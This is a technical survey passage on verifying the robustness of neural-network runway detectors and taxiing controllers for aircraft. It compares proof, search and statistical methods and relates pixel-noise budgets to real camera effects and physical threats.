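Many of the other images may lack a certificate because the bounds are loose, not because camera movement can fool the classifier. If the shrunken image covers 60°, moving the camera 10 cm sideways at a distance of 150 m shifts the runway by less than a fiftieth of a pixel. With a contrast of 60 grey levels, that changes a pixel at the runway's edge by about one grey level. In the benchmark tests, the method widened every pixel's bounds by at least 2.6 grey levels in each direction to make them sound. If the runway test used the same setting, the added margin was larger than the effect of the movement, and Venus had to allow for independent noise on every pixel.

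The ranges are still large compared with those in the annual verification competition. Ladner and colleagues describe a test in which a camera moves by about 0.01 mm or turns by about 0.00025° while viewing an indoor object. The test uses images of 32 × 56 pixels and gives each pixel a separate range of values, which discards the information that all the pixels move together.

Covering a whole approach this way would take a certificate for each of about 170 million starting images, even without any sideways or vertical deviation. The original LARD cone allows 20° of roll, 8° of pitch and 20° of yaw, which gives 3,200 combinations in steps of 1°, and these would be repeated every 10 cm along the centreline from 5.6 km to 150 m. Each certificate would also have to cover combined movements. Higher resolution adds to the difficulty by making each pixel's curve much more complicated, because a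 yaw of 1° moves the scene by half a pixel at 32 × 32 but by at least 15 pixels at 1024 × 1024.

### Searching for the worst roll angle

A search only needs to run the network, so it can handle a full-size landing chain. Theau and Ducoffe tested YOLOv8-Pose and a PnP solver on 100 images from LARD 2.0 in August 2026. They rotated each image in either direction, up to a limit that ranged from 2° to 30° across tests, and in some tests also changed its contrast. They regard up to 5° as normal turbulence, 10° to 15° as heavy turbulence or a tight manoeuvre, and 20° to 30° as extreme. An image "survives" if the search finds no change that raises the position error above 1,000 m.

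They compared random sampling with a gradient-based attack and with GeoRobust, a search method from *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023). For the gradient-based attack, they replaced the usual PnP solver with one that supplies gradients. GeoRobust tests the middle of the allowed range, divides the range into three, and tests the middle of each new part. It then keeps dividing the parts that look most likely to contain a larger error, including some large parts it has barely explored.

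The gradient-based attack did no better than random sampling for roll alone, and did worse for roll and contrast together. The position error rises and falls many times as the angle changes, so a method that always moves uphill stops at the nearest peak. GeoRobust found the most failures at every roll limit. The table gives survival rates, with the first two rows inferred from the median error.

| Allowed change | Search | Images that survive |
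|---|---|---|
| Roll ±10°, contrast factor 0.7 to 1.4 | Gradient-based | At least half |
| Roll ±10°, contrast factor 0.7 to 1.4 | GeoRobust, 2 seconds per image | At most half |
| Roll about ±15°, runway closer than 2,600 m | GeoRobust | Under 10% |
| Roll about ±30°, more distant runways | GeoRobust | Under 10% |
| Roll ±30°, contrast factor 0.4 to 2.5 | GeoRobust | Nearly 0% |

Closer runways fail at smaller angles, which is surprising because a one-pixel error usually corresponds to fewer metres at short range. The network may be failing at angles missing from its training data, since LARD 2.0 includes roll of up to 30° far from the runway but only about 10° close to it. Each distance group contains only about 25 images.

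Survival is weak evidence of safety because the 1,000 m limit is about five times the chain's ordinary median error. An aircraft 900 m from the runway threshold would pass even if the system placed it on the threshold. Failures are more informative, but they include images in which the network misses the runway or one of its corners. Each miss counts as a 5,000 m error, although missing the runway is less dangerous than reporting a wrong position.

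### Why the search does not give a certificate

GeoRobust converges on the worst case only in the long run, so a certificate depends on how close it is when it stops. Wang and colleagues proved that, after $T$ rounds with $n$ adjustable parameters,

$$\text{true worst error} - \text{largest error found} < \frac{K}{(T+1)^{1/n}}$$

where $K$ is the Lipschitz constant of the error, with each parameter rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

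Suppose the largest error found in 30 rounds over a roll range of ±15° is 700 m. If the error changes by at most 100 m per degree, $K$ is 3,000 m and the remaining gap is less than 97 m. The true worst error is then below 800 m, which would certify the 1,000 m limit. If the error can change by 1,000 m per degree, the gap could be 968 m and the limit is not certified. Adding contrast as a second parameter widens the possible gap in the first case to 539 m, even if $K$ stays the same.

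Nobody knows $K$ for the landing chain. GeoRobust estimates it from the steepest slope between the points it has tested, so the estimate may be too low. It often works well in practice. For an ImageNet classifier under combined rotation, scaling and shifts, GeoRobust gave the same 46% accuracy as an extensive grid search, in about 4.5 seconds per image.

The landing chain may not have a finite $K$. If a slight rotation makes the detector lose the runway, the recorded error jumps from perhaps 200 m to 5,000 m. Theau and Ducoffe prove convergence only if the detector keeps selecting the same box, its corners move smoothly, and the PnP solver stays away from unstable configurations. Sudden detection failures break these conditions.

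GeoRobust also narrowed the active search area by over 80% in ten rounds. The algorithm only postpones searching the dropped regions, although Theau and Ducoffe describe them as mathematically safe. For example, if three equal ranges of angles have errors of 300, 290 and 280 m at their midpoints, the basic rule divides only the first, even though the worst angle could be in the second. The algorithm must return to the other two later to guarantee convergence. The researchers suggest giving the area still active to an exact verifier, which could confirm failures there, but a certificate would also have to cover the dropped regions.

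Adversarial training on pixel changes may not help much with camera movement. Wang and colleagues compared two versions of the Inception v3 classifier under combined rotation, scaling and shifts. The ordinary version kept an accuracy of 28.2%, and the adversarially trained one kept 30.6%.

### Writing the camera as a neural network

All the methods above start from an existing image. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) instead calculates the image from the aircraft's position, so that a proof can cover every position in a region. It models the camera as a ReLU network with hand-set weights and connects its output to the network that steers the aircraft. An existing verifier can then check the combined network.

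ReLU networks cannot represent the division in the perspective formula exactly. The researchers avoided this problem by describing the aircraft's state through the image positions of the runway's end points. A pixel is white if the line between two of those points crosses any of the pixel's four edges. Testing for a crossing takes 68 ReLU units per pixel for each runway line. A 16 × 16 image therefore needs about 35,000 units for the two sides of the runway, and a 1024 × 1024 image would need over 140 million.

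The test used 16 × 16 black-and-white images that showed only the two runway lines. The aircraft flew at a constant 25 m/s, pointed straight along the runway, and could only change its pitch. The proof had three steps:

1. Divide the possible states into 4,096 cells.
2. Find how far the steering command can differ from its value at the centre of a cell without letting the aircraft reach a forbidden state. The answer was 1.1 radians per second, or 63° per second.
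3. Use the verifier to prove that the network's command stays within that limit throughout each cell.

Santa Cruz and Shoukry report that the system passed. The third step took an average of 76 seconds per cell. At that rate, all 4,096 cells would take about 86 hours.

The proven property is very weak. The only forbidden state was 800 m along the runway axis and 200 m high, with a pitch of 1 radian, or 57°. The check covered only 20 time steps, or 2 seconds of flight. The proof does not show that the aircraft lands safely or stays on its glide path. The method also cannot handle image noise, and a real photograph contains far more than two lines.

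### A certified position from an event camera

*Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2023) used the same camera model to bound the position error in scenes that contain other objects. The images were 640 × 480, black and white, and came from an event camera, which responds to changes in brightness.

Their system divides the possible camera states into regions. For each region, it calculates which pixels the runway could light up and blacks out the rest. It then checks whether the remaining pixels form a line at an angle and position that the runway could have from that region. The matching region must contain the camera. An ordinary neural network also estimates the position from the filtered image. If its estimate lies outside the matching region, the system uses that region's centre instead. This limits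 the error that an unverified network can cause, and the guarantee applies to new images as well as labelled test images.

The guarantee relies on two assumptions about the scene:

- nothing else in view looks like a runway; and
- no stray pixels appear close to the real runway lines.

A parallel taxiway or road could break the first assumption, and rain or lights beside the runway could break the second. The system cannot independently check either one in flight. The later method in *Perception with Guarantees* tolerates some wrong pixels.

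The runway in the experiment was 20 cm wide and 30 cm long. The camera stayed 1.6 to 1.8 m away from it and 0.8 to 1 m above it, with no sideways movement. At the scale of a runway 45 m wide, the camera would be about 380 m away and 200 m high, looking down at the runway at about 28°. An aircraft on a normal approach looks down at about 3°, so the runway's length appears strongly compressed.

Preparing the filters for the 27 regions took about nine hours. The researchers recorded 1,320 images and reported errors for two of them, 0.078 and 0.045, in a measure that appears to combine metres and radians. Always guessing the middle of the tested range would give an error of at most 0.17. Both errors were below the guaranteed bound, but the study does not give its value, so it is unclear how useful the guarantee would be for landing.

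## Guarantees over images made by a learned generator

Hand-written camera geometry can describe a flat surface or a few runway lines, but not worn paint, shadows or grass. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to generate the camera image instead. A verifier can then treat this generator and the aircraft's perception network as a single network and prove where the aircraft will go. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so its value depends on how well those images match the camera's.

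### Joining a generator to the perception network

The generator $G$ takes the aircraft's state $s$ and a few hidden variables $z$, which stand for everything else that can change the picture. The perception network $N$ reads the drawn image and estimates the state:

$$\hat{s} = N\big(G(s, z)\big)$$

The image is now an internal layer of the joined network. For taxiing, this network has four inputs (lateral position, heading and two hidden variables), so nobody has to define which pixel patterns count as a picture of a runway.

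Katz and colleagues verified a network from Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*. It steers a Cessna taxiing at 5 m/s along a runway in the X-Plane flight simulator. The wing camera's 200 × 360 colour images are too large for the verifier, so the software shrinks them:

1. Crop out the sky and the aircraft's nose.
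2. Resize the image to 128 × 256 pixels and convert it to greyscale.
3. Divide it into 128 squares and average the 16 brightest pixels in each, which keeps the thin painted lines visible.
4. Shift all the values so that their mean is 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The result is an 8 × 16 image, which the perception network reads with only 32 ReLU neurons.

The generator is a generative adversarial network (GAN). During training, a second network learns to distinguish generated images from training images, and the generator learns to produce images that the second network misclassifies. The training set held 10,000 simulated images from one 200 m stretch of runway. The first generator was a convolutional network that most verifiers could not handle, so Katz and colleagues trained a plain ReLU network, with four layers of 256 neurons, to copy it.

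The two hidden variables are meant to capture the aircraft's position along the runway, which determines whether the camera sees a centreline dash or a gap. Each originally ran from −1 to 1. The generator often drew unrealistic artefacts near those limits, so the proof covers only values from −0.8 to 0.8.

### Following one cell

Katz and colleagues divided the states into 128 × 128 cells, each covering 0.17 m of sideways position and 0.47° of heading. In the example cell, the aircraft is 3.09 to 3.27 m right of the centreline and points 0° to 0.47° to the right. The steering range in step 2 is invented, but the rest follows the published set-up.

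1. **Image.** The generator can draw many images for this cell, one for each combination of position, heading and hidden variables.
2. **Steering.** The steering angle is $\phi = -0.74\,\hat{p} - 0.44\,\hat{\theta}$, where $\hat{p}$ is the estimated lateral position in metres and $\hat{\theta}$ the estimated heading in degrees. Perfect estimates would give between −2.6° and −2.3°. Suppose the verifier proves that the actual range is −3.0° to −1.8°.
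3. **Movement.** The aircraft holds the steering angle for one second, in 20 updates of $\Delta t = 0.05$ s:

$$p \leftarrow p + v\,\Delta t \sin\theta, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{v}{L}\,\Delta t \tan\phi$$

For a speed $v$ of 5 m/s and a wheelbase $L$ of 5 m, the aircraft ends up 2.97 to 3.23 m from the centreline, with a heading between −3.0° and −1.3°.

4. **Next cells.** This range overlaps ten cells, and the method treats all of them as reachable.

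Repeating this for every cell gives a map of possible moves. If no chain of moves from a cell leads off the runway, every starting state in that cell is safe.

The proof succeeded for any position on the runway, provided the heading error was reasonably small. It was inconclusive near the edges when the aircraft pointed outwards, probably because the aircraft had too little time to turn. When the aircraft started within 10 m of the centreline and 10° of its direction, the reachable cells shrank to a small region near the centre within 16 seconds.

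This guarantee covers the aircraft's path, which most image certificates do not. But the safety limit was loose: the aircraft only had to stay within 10 m of the centreline, compared with the 1.5 m that Boeing required of its own taxiing system.

### Composition and unrolling

The method overestimates where the aircraft can go. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) identified and reduced two causes of this overestimate in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*.

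One arises within a single step, because step 3 above combines the leftmost starting heading with the hardest left turn, although the controller turns hardest left when the aircraft points furthest right. Even with perfect estimates, the calculated headings after one second would span 0.80°. Keeping track of which steering angle belongs to which state reduces this to 0.39°. Cai and colleagues do this by combining the generator, the perception network and the equations of motion into one calculation.

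The other cause is rounding outwards to whole cells after every step. Unrolling joins two or more control periods into one larger network and rounds only at the end.

| | Original method | Composition | Composition, two periods unrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells reachable from one cell after two steps | 55 | 40 | 25 |
| Cells in the final region | 661 | 383 | 240 |
| Time for the aircraft to settle there | 22 s | 22 s | 26 s |
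| Computing time | not reported | 51 hours | 3,955 hours |

The original method's final region is 175% larger than the one from two-period unrolling. But unrolling took about 77 times as much computing time as composition alone, because each extra period adds another copy of the networks and two more hidden variables. (The times are totals over machines of different speeds, so the ratio is approximate.)

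A coarser grid might save some of that time. With cells twice as wide and twice as high, only the unrolled method could still prove that the aircraft stays on the runway.

Unrolling matters more when the state changes slowly. Cai and colleagues also studied a car that updates its braking 20 times a second. The car may cross only part of a cell in one period, but rounding outwards means the next cell towards the obstacle counts as reachable. Repeated often enough, this makes a collision seem possible from anywhere. Of 10,000 cells, the method proved none safe with one period, 384 with two and 2,669 with three.

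### Hidden variables with a physical meaning

A guarantee for GAN variables between −0.8 and 0.8 does not correspond to any stated range of light or weather. In September 2026, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, replaced them with physical quantities. Their generator, which they call a world model, learns from simulated images labelled with the state and the conditions. It builds a picture from the state alone, and the hidden variables then rescale and shift each channel as a whole:

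$$h' = \gamma(z)\,h + \beta(z)$$

Here $h$ is one channel of the picture, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are linear functions of the hidden variables. The state therefore controls where things appear, and the conditions control how they look.

In a colour version of the braking test, the hidden variable is the height of the sun, from 0° to 90°. A proof covers every height in that range, but it also covers cases where the height changes abruptly between frames, which makes the proof harder to obtain than necessary.

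For taxiing, Akinwande and colleagues compared only the images and did not run a new proof. The table gives the root-mean-square pixel error on about 1,000 test frames, converted to grey levels, and structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images.

| Generator | Parameters | Pixel error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional GAN | 2.76 million | 10.6 | 0.855 |
| ReLU copy used in the 2021 proof | 232,000 | 10.4 | 0.849 |
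| Smallest world model | 50,000 | 9.4 | 0.867 |
| Largest world model | 231,000 | 8.2 | 0.904 |

The world models match the frames better, but the comparison does not show that they cover more of what the camera sees. Every generator drew its images with the hidden variables at the middle of their range, though other settings might have matched a given frame more closely. This may favour the world models, which learn to minimise pixel error, because a blurred average of dash and gap has a lower pixel error than a sharp dash in the wrong place. The taxiing versions also seem to lack a physical hidden variable.

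The available computing times come from the braking tests. With a greyscale GAN, a new combination of verification methods took 1,043 hours on Nvidia H100 graphics processors to settle all 10,000 cells. It proved 6,536 safe and found at least one starting point that leads to a collision in each of the other 3,464. With the colour world model, it settled 82% of the cells in 550 hours, and Akinwande and colleagues estimate that the whole grid would take about 3,600 hours. The verification problem for an earlier colour GAN was too large for the processor's memory. Training the colour world model took about 30 seconds, so verification accounts for nearly all the computing time.

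The colour world model had a pixel error of 30 grey levels on images of only 32 × 32 pixels. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that there is no formal guarantee that their generators' images match the camera's.

### Measuring the gap to the camera

Katz and colleagues proposed a recall score, the share of training images that lie within a chosen distance of an image the generator can produce. They used a verifier to find the closest generated image to each training image. In the worst match, an edge line was at a slightly wrong angle. Recall tests coverage directly, but they calculated it on the training images, so it does not show how well the generator would match new ones. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses a different kind of generator, a variational autoencoder, and also treats its error as something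 to measure.

Pixel error can be a poor guide to what the controller will do. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, trained a generator to reproduce the controller's response as well as the image. On a task in which a car climbs a hill, this cut the average error in the controller's commands from 0.248 to 0.018, while the pixel error rose slightly. They also measured how far the car's path with generated images strayed from its path with the original ones, which is closer to what a safety proof needs. Their generator has no hidden variables, which makes proofs tighter, but it produces only one image per state and so cannot represent a change in lighting.

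Julian and colleagues' attacks on the taxiing network suggest how small the gap would have to be. They looked for sequences of disturbed images that would steer the aircraft off the runway. They succeeded with changes of up to 7.1 grey levels per pixel, sustained over 26 images at one per second, but found no such sequence at 6.9 grey levels. Random disturbances of up to 8.9 grey levels never moved the aircraft more than 5 m from the centreline, even though the software picked the most damaging of 5,000 random patterns for each image. An error of 8 grey levels in a generator could therefore be harmless or could steer the aircraft off the runway, depending on its pattern.

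Engineers could make a stronger argument by showing that every camera image lies within some distance of a generated one, then verifying the controller on all images within that distance of a generated one. Katz and colleagues list combining generated images with added noise as future work. For this network, the distance would have to be below about 7 grey levels in every pixel, because attacks succeed above that. Even the best taxiing generator has a larger typical error, at least with its hidden variables at the middle setting.

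The other half of the argument can only be statistical, since nobody can list every image a camera might take. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) bounds, with a stated confidence, the gap between the motion a simulator predicts and the motion of the actual system. No equivalent bound appears to exist for images from an aircraft camera.

### Markings, darkness and attacks

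Katz and colleagues proved the safety of a taxiing network that Julian and colleagues had already caused to steer off the runway by disturbing its input images. The results are compatible because the proof covers only images the generator can produce, and the disturbed images are not among them. A proof based on a generator trained on ordinary images therefore does not protect against an attacker. The two studies also used slightly different steering rules and models of the aircraft's motion.

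Ordinary scenery can cause the same problem. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, tested a larger taxiing network on full-size simulator images of the same runway. They rendered an image for each of about a million combinations of position and heading and calculated from which starting points the aircraft would leave the runway. From one area, the network mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline and steered the aircraft off. When the researchers painted over the marking in the images, the aircraft taxied normally.

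It also taxied normally at night, when the marking was too dark to see. From another starting area, the aircraft stayed on the runway in the morning but left it at night because the centreline was too faint.

A generator can reliably draw such a marking, or a centreline at night, only if its training images include them. Katz and colleagues used images from one stretch of one runway and left other weather and times of day to future work. Shifting every image to the same mean brightness should remove a uniform change in light, but not a shadow or a faded line. Testing on simulator images directly avoids the generator's errors, but it still relies on the simulator and does not prove anything about the positions between those tested.

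### Replies to the objection

Cai and colleagues accept that safety with a generator does not guarantee safety in the real world, but they argue that their method goes beyond simulation and testing. That is fair for the conditions the generator represents, because the proof covers every combination of state and hidden variables, including rare ones that random tests would miss. The proof does not cover conditions that the generator leaves out.

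Another option is to drop the generator and measure how often the perception network is wrong. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) did this for Boeing's TaxiNet with 11,108 images. For one of three heading classes, the network was right 67.5% of the time. The paper then used these error rates in a probabilistic model of the aircraft to calculate the chance of leaving the taxiway, with a confidence interval. This method works for networks of any size, but it assumes the images are representative and conditions stay the same. The model also samples a new error at every step, whereas a shadow or skid mark can mislead a network for several frames in a row. A proof that uses a generator allows for these repeated errors, provided the generator can depict their cause.

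The assumption of constant conditions matters because a network's accuracy can depend heavily on lighting. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, report that TaxiNet estimated heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. They therefore built a separate error model for each condition and calculated limits on the risk when conditions change in any order. Each condition still needs its own set of images, so the method cannot account for a condition that nobody anticipated.

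In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) include uncertainty about new conditions in the guarantee. They give each error rate a range, then prove a minimum probability of safety for all rates within those ranges. For a new environment, they collect data and calculate the probability that its error rates fall inside the ranges. The result might be 95% confidence that at least 99% of runs are safe. If the new environment looks very different, the confidence drops, which is a sign that engineers shouldn't rely on the proof there. They tested the method on an artificial navigation task and the hill-climbing car. Using it for an aircraft would require labelled images from each new airport and type of weather.

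## What the pixel budgets correspond to in the physical world

The relevance of a proof about generated images depends on how well they match the camera's. The relevance of a proof about a pixel budget likewise depends on whether anything that happens to an aircraft camera changes its images in the way and by the amount the budget covers. For runway bounding boxes, the certified noise budgets are smaller than the random noise of an ordinary camera. The noise budget for the Airbus taxiing classifier is large enough to be realistic, but the classifier is proven robust at that size on only about a fifth of its images. Several brightness and contrast budgets are also realistic, but no proof covers a change in both together.

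### The main budgets in common units

Most studies scale pixel values from 0 to 1, so multiplying a budget by 255 converts it to grey levels. VerifIoU's noise budget of 0.0004 is a tenth of a grey level. If each of an image's $n$ values changes by $g$ grey levels, the ℓ2 size of the change is

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_2 = \frac{g}{255}\sqrt{n}$$

A 1024 × 1024 colour image has about 3.1 million values, and the square root of that is about 1,774. Spread evenly over the image, LipSSD's ℓ2 budget of 1 therefore changes each value by 255/1,774 ≈ 0.14 grey levels. An attacker could also use the whole budget to turn one colour value of one pixel from zero to full brightness. Many people would not notice a uniform brightness shift of 0.02, or about five grey levels, but its ℓ2 size is 0.02 × 1,774 ≈ 35, which is 35 times LipSSD's budget.

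The table puts the main studies side by side. The ℓ2 column gives the size of the largest change in each set.

| Study | Input | Change allowed | Largest ℓ2 size | Clean result | Result with the change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, VerifIoU | 256 × 256 colour | Noise, 0.10 grey levels | 0.18 | not given | 97.2% of boxes | Proof |
| | | Brightness, 2.0 grey levels | 3.5 | not given | 66.7% of boxes | Proof |
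| Kouvaros and colleagues, Boeing classifier | 255 × 255 colour | Noise, 0.26 grey levels | 0.44 | about 70% | 6 of 20 images | Proof |
| Elboher and colleagues | 32 × 32 grey-scale | Noise, 12.75 grey levels | 1.6 | 85.3% | 21.4% of images | Proof |
| | | Brightness, 25.5 grey levels | 3.2 | 85.3% | 97.8% of images | Proof |
| Brückner and colleagues, YOLOv3-tiny | 128 × 128 colour | Brightness, 25.5 grey levels | 22 | mAP@50 0.988 | 50 of 50 images | Proof |
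| Durand and colleagues | 32 × 32 | Camera moves 10 cm | | 90.5% | 16% of images | Proof |
| Liu and colleagues, everyday photographs | 640 × 640 colour | Random noise, up to 2 grey levels | 8.7 | | 85% to 97% of robust objects | Sampling |
| Lébé and colleagues, LipSSD | 1024 × 1024 colour | ℓ2 budget, 0.14 grey levels on average | 1 | mAP@50 0.948 | mAP@50 0.203 | Attacks only |
| Theau and Ducoffe, landing chain | 1024 × 1024 colour | Roll of 10° and contrast | | median error 201 m | at most half survive | Search |

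The conversions for Boeing, VerifIoU and YOLOv3-tiny assume pixel values from 0 to 1. The federated runway network has no conversion because its study states no budget.

The only proof of robustness to noise above one grey level is for a 32 × 32 image. The other proofs with large budgets cover brightness changes, which vary a single number. At 1024 × 1024, the runway studies report attack tests and searches but no proofs.

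A certificate in one norm is usually of little use in the other. VerifIoU's noise set allows each image value to change by at most 0.0004, so it includes changes with an ℓ2 size of 0.18 only if they are spread almost uniformly over the whole image.

### Sensor noise and rounding

A camera pixel counts electrons released by light, and the count varies randomly even when the scene is constant. This variation, called shot noise, has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{N}$ when the average count is $N$, so a pixel holding 10,000 electrons varies by about 100, or 1%. If 10,000 electrons correspond to white, that is 2.5 grey levels. A pixel at half that brightness varies by 1.8 grey levels. In poor light, a camera might amplify the signal so that 1,000 electrons count as white, which raises the noise near white to 8 grey levels.

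These figures come from basic physics because none of the studies in the table measured an aircraft camera's noise. Elboher and colleagues name thermal noise and impulse noise as further sources but give no values. LARD's rendered images contain no aircraft camera noise.

Shrinking an image can reduce noise by averaging neighbouring pixels. VerifIoU's inputs are LARD images shrunk from 2448 × 2648 pixels to 256 × 256, so each input value could average about 99 original pixels. Noise of 2.5 grey levels would then fall to about 0.25, still above the noise budget of 0.10, and the largest change among the image's 196,608 values would typically be about 1.1. An ordinary noisy photograph therefore lies well outside the certified set around its noise-free version. If the software stores the shrunken image in 8 bits, rounding alone changes values by up to 0.5 grey levels.

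The Airbus classifier's budget leaves much more room for sensor noise. Even without averaging, noise of 2.5 grey levels would almost never change any of its 1,024 pixels by more than the budget of 12.75. For the 21.4% of images with a proof, sensor noise within that budget cannot change the label.

A full-size colour image would need a similar budget. With noise of 2.5 grey levels everywhere, the largest change among 3.1 million values is usually around 13. A limit on the worst pixel must therefore be about five times the typical change. The proof has to cover images in which every pixel changes by that maximum amount.

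Ordinary noise on a 1024 × 1024 colour image has an ℓ2 norm of about 18, compared with LipSSD's budget of 1, but it is spread randomly over millions of directions. For a detector that adds up weighted pixel values, the part of the noise that affects its output has a standard deviation of only 2.5/255 ≈ 0.01, whatever the resolution. A certified radius of 0.1 would then give a margin of ten standard deviations. Real networks are not linear, so this suggests that they resist sensor noise but does not prove it.

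### Exposure, haze, stray light and compression

Other everyday effects change many pixels together and by larger amounts. The table gives simple worked examples for a 1024 × 1024 colour image, assuming pixel values are proportional to light.

| Effect | Assumed case | Change in grey levels | ℓ2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 8 bits | Any image | up to 0.5 | about 2 |
| JPEG compression, quality 90 | Each 8 × 8 block loses its finest pattern | up to 2.4 | up to 9 |
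| Shot noise | White is 10,000 electrons | 1.8 to 2.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Stray light | 5% of white, spread evenly | 13 | 89 |
| Longer exposure | One third of a stop, pixels at 100 | 26 | 181 |
| Haze | Visibility 10 km, scene 2 km away | 23 to 50 | 160 to 350 |

The JPEG row uses the example brightness table in the JPEG standard, which rounds the finest pattern at this quality to multiples of 20.

The haze row uses the fog formula from the discussion of bad weather. At a visibility of 10 km, which is good weather for flying, about 55% of the light from a scene 2 km away reaches the camera. If the haze has a brightness of 200 grey levels, a runway at 150 rises to 173 and grass at 90 rises to 140, so the difference between them shrinks from 60 to 33. The largest contrast budget in VerifIoU's published results is 3%. At 2 km, haze keeps the loss of contrast within that budget only if visibility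 is at least about 200 km.

VerifIoU's contrast change multiplies every pixel by the same factor, so it also models a longer or shorter exposure. Photographic cameras commonly adjust exposure in steps of a third of a stop, each of which changes the light by 26%. A camera built for aircraft might adjust more finely, but a 3% budget would still cover only a small exposure correction.

Elboher and colleagues tested larger changes in contrast and brightness, but never both together. Their contrast formula stretches values around a fixed mean of 66 grey levels. A 26% longer exposure is equivalent to raising contrast by 26% around that mean and adding 17 grey levels of brightness. The haze example is equivalent to cutting contrast by 45% and adding 60 grey levels of brightness. Each change is within the tested range on its own, but no proof covers the combinations. A verifier could handle both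 together, because the formula is linear in contrast and brightness when the original pixels are fixed. The formula would still assume that the haze is equally thick across the image.

Strong sun glare is harder because it can saturate pixels and destroy the information in them. The brightness proofs don't cover this loss.

### Which guarantees cover which threats

| Threat | Change to the image | Closest guarantee | What an attacker needs |
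|---|---|---|---|
| Digital tampering | Any pixel values | Noise proofs, up to their budget | Access to the data between camera and network |
| Projected light | Added light in a chosen pattern | Noise proofs if the pattern is faint | A powerful projector with a view of the runway |
| Altered markings | Large changes in a small area | Patch certificates, untested on runways | Access to the airfield |
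| Dirt on the lens | Soft dimming or blur | Noise proofs if the dimming is slight | Access to the aircraft, or just bad luck |
| Camera misalignment | The whole picture turns or shifts | Proofs for small classifiers | Access to the mount, or just wear |

Digital tampering fits a noise budget best because the attacker can set each pixel independently. But an attacker who controls the data could also replace the whole image, so a budget is realistic only if something limits the attacker, such as a monitor that compares two cameras. The monitor would have to tolerate noise from both cameras, which typically makes their images differ by about 3.6 grey levels per pixel. It might therefore miss changes of a few grey levels, so a useful certificate would have to cover at least those changes.

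The attacker would also need a copy of the network, or one similar enough for the attack to transfer. Lébé and colleagues used 40 to 50 steps to attack each image. At ten images per second, that would take 400 to 500 forward and backward passes per second. A pattern prepared in advance that works on many images would avoid this real-time computation.

**Projected light** is impractical on a sunlit runway. Direct sunlight delivers about 100,000 lux, so brightening a runway from grey level 150 to 151 takes about 670 lux of added light. Covering an area 45 m wide and 100 m long would take three million lumens, while a large cinema projector produces tens of thousands. At night, 50,000 lumens spread over the same area would give about 11 lux, far more than moonlight, and a pattern projected at that level could exceed any of the certified noise budgets.

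**Altered markings** can fall within a small ℓ2 budget when they are far from the camera. For the LARD 2.0 sample camera, on a 3° approach 2 km from the marking, one pixel covers about 97 square metres of runway. A budget of 1 lets an attacker change about two pixels by 100 grey levels each, which corresponds to repainting 210 square metres. At 500 m, the same budget corresponds to repainting only 13 square metres. An ℓ2 certificate of this size would therefore cover a real physical threat, but no runway detector has such a certificate.

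**Dirt** close to the lens is out of focus, so it dims a wide area slightly. A speck 0.5 mm across in front of a 10 mm aperture blocks 0.25% of the light, which lowers a pixel with a value of 150 by about 0.4 grey levels. A 2 mm insect blocks 4% and lowers the same pixel by 6. Both drops exceed VerifIoU's noise budgets but fall within the Airbus budget of 12.75, as long as the dirt does not also scatter light or blur the picture.

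**Misalignment** needs a different kind of proof. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) describes Super-DeepG, which certifies classifiers against rotation, shifting, scaling and shearing. Like the method for camera movement, it bounds each pixel's value with straight lines as the angle changes. An older tool, DeepG, found these lines with an optimisation program, then searched step by step for the largest error between the tested angles. Super-DeepG instead tries a line through each sampled point, keeps the best one, and checks an even grid of angles in a single pass on a graphics card.

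Super-DeepG and DeepG both certified 65% of CIFAR-10 images for every rotation of up to 10° in either direction, on a network with 74% clean accuracy. That range matches the full roll range in the original LARD. Super-DeepG took 7.6 seconds per image and DeepG took 2,390, although DeepG ran on an ordinary processor. On the larger TinyImageNet images, Super-DeepG certified 18% for rotations of up to 5°, using a network without special training for rotation. Cohen and colleagues are developing the method for runway detection but have tested it only on classifiers.

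A complete proof about the network would not rule out position errors caused by a misaligned camera, so calibration has to catch them. If a camera points half a degree to one side and the system doesn't know it, the estimated position will be wrong by 17 m sideways at 2 km, even if the network locates every corner perfectly.

### The dispute over norm budgets

Critics say that norm budgets do not describe real threats. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) defends the budgets but reports two objections. One is that they are too weak, because real attackers do not have to keep their changes small. The other is that they are too strong, because they give the attacker control over every pixel, which few attackers have. Durand and colleagues add that a norm budget large enough to include a change of viewpoint also includes so many irrelevant images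 that proving robustness becomes impossible.

The objection holds for the smallest budgets. Noise of 0.10 grey levels on a runway image is less than sensor noise, and an attacker who could tamper with pixels would have no reason to stop there. The same is true of the Boeing classifier's budget of 0.26. The objection does not apply to the Airbus noise budget, which is larger than the sensor noise, compression and light dirt in the examples above. It also fails to account for distant markings, which are small in the ℓ2 norm because they cover so few pixels.

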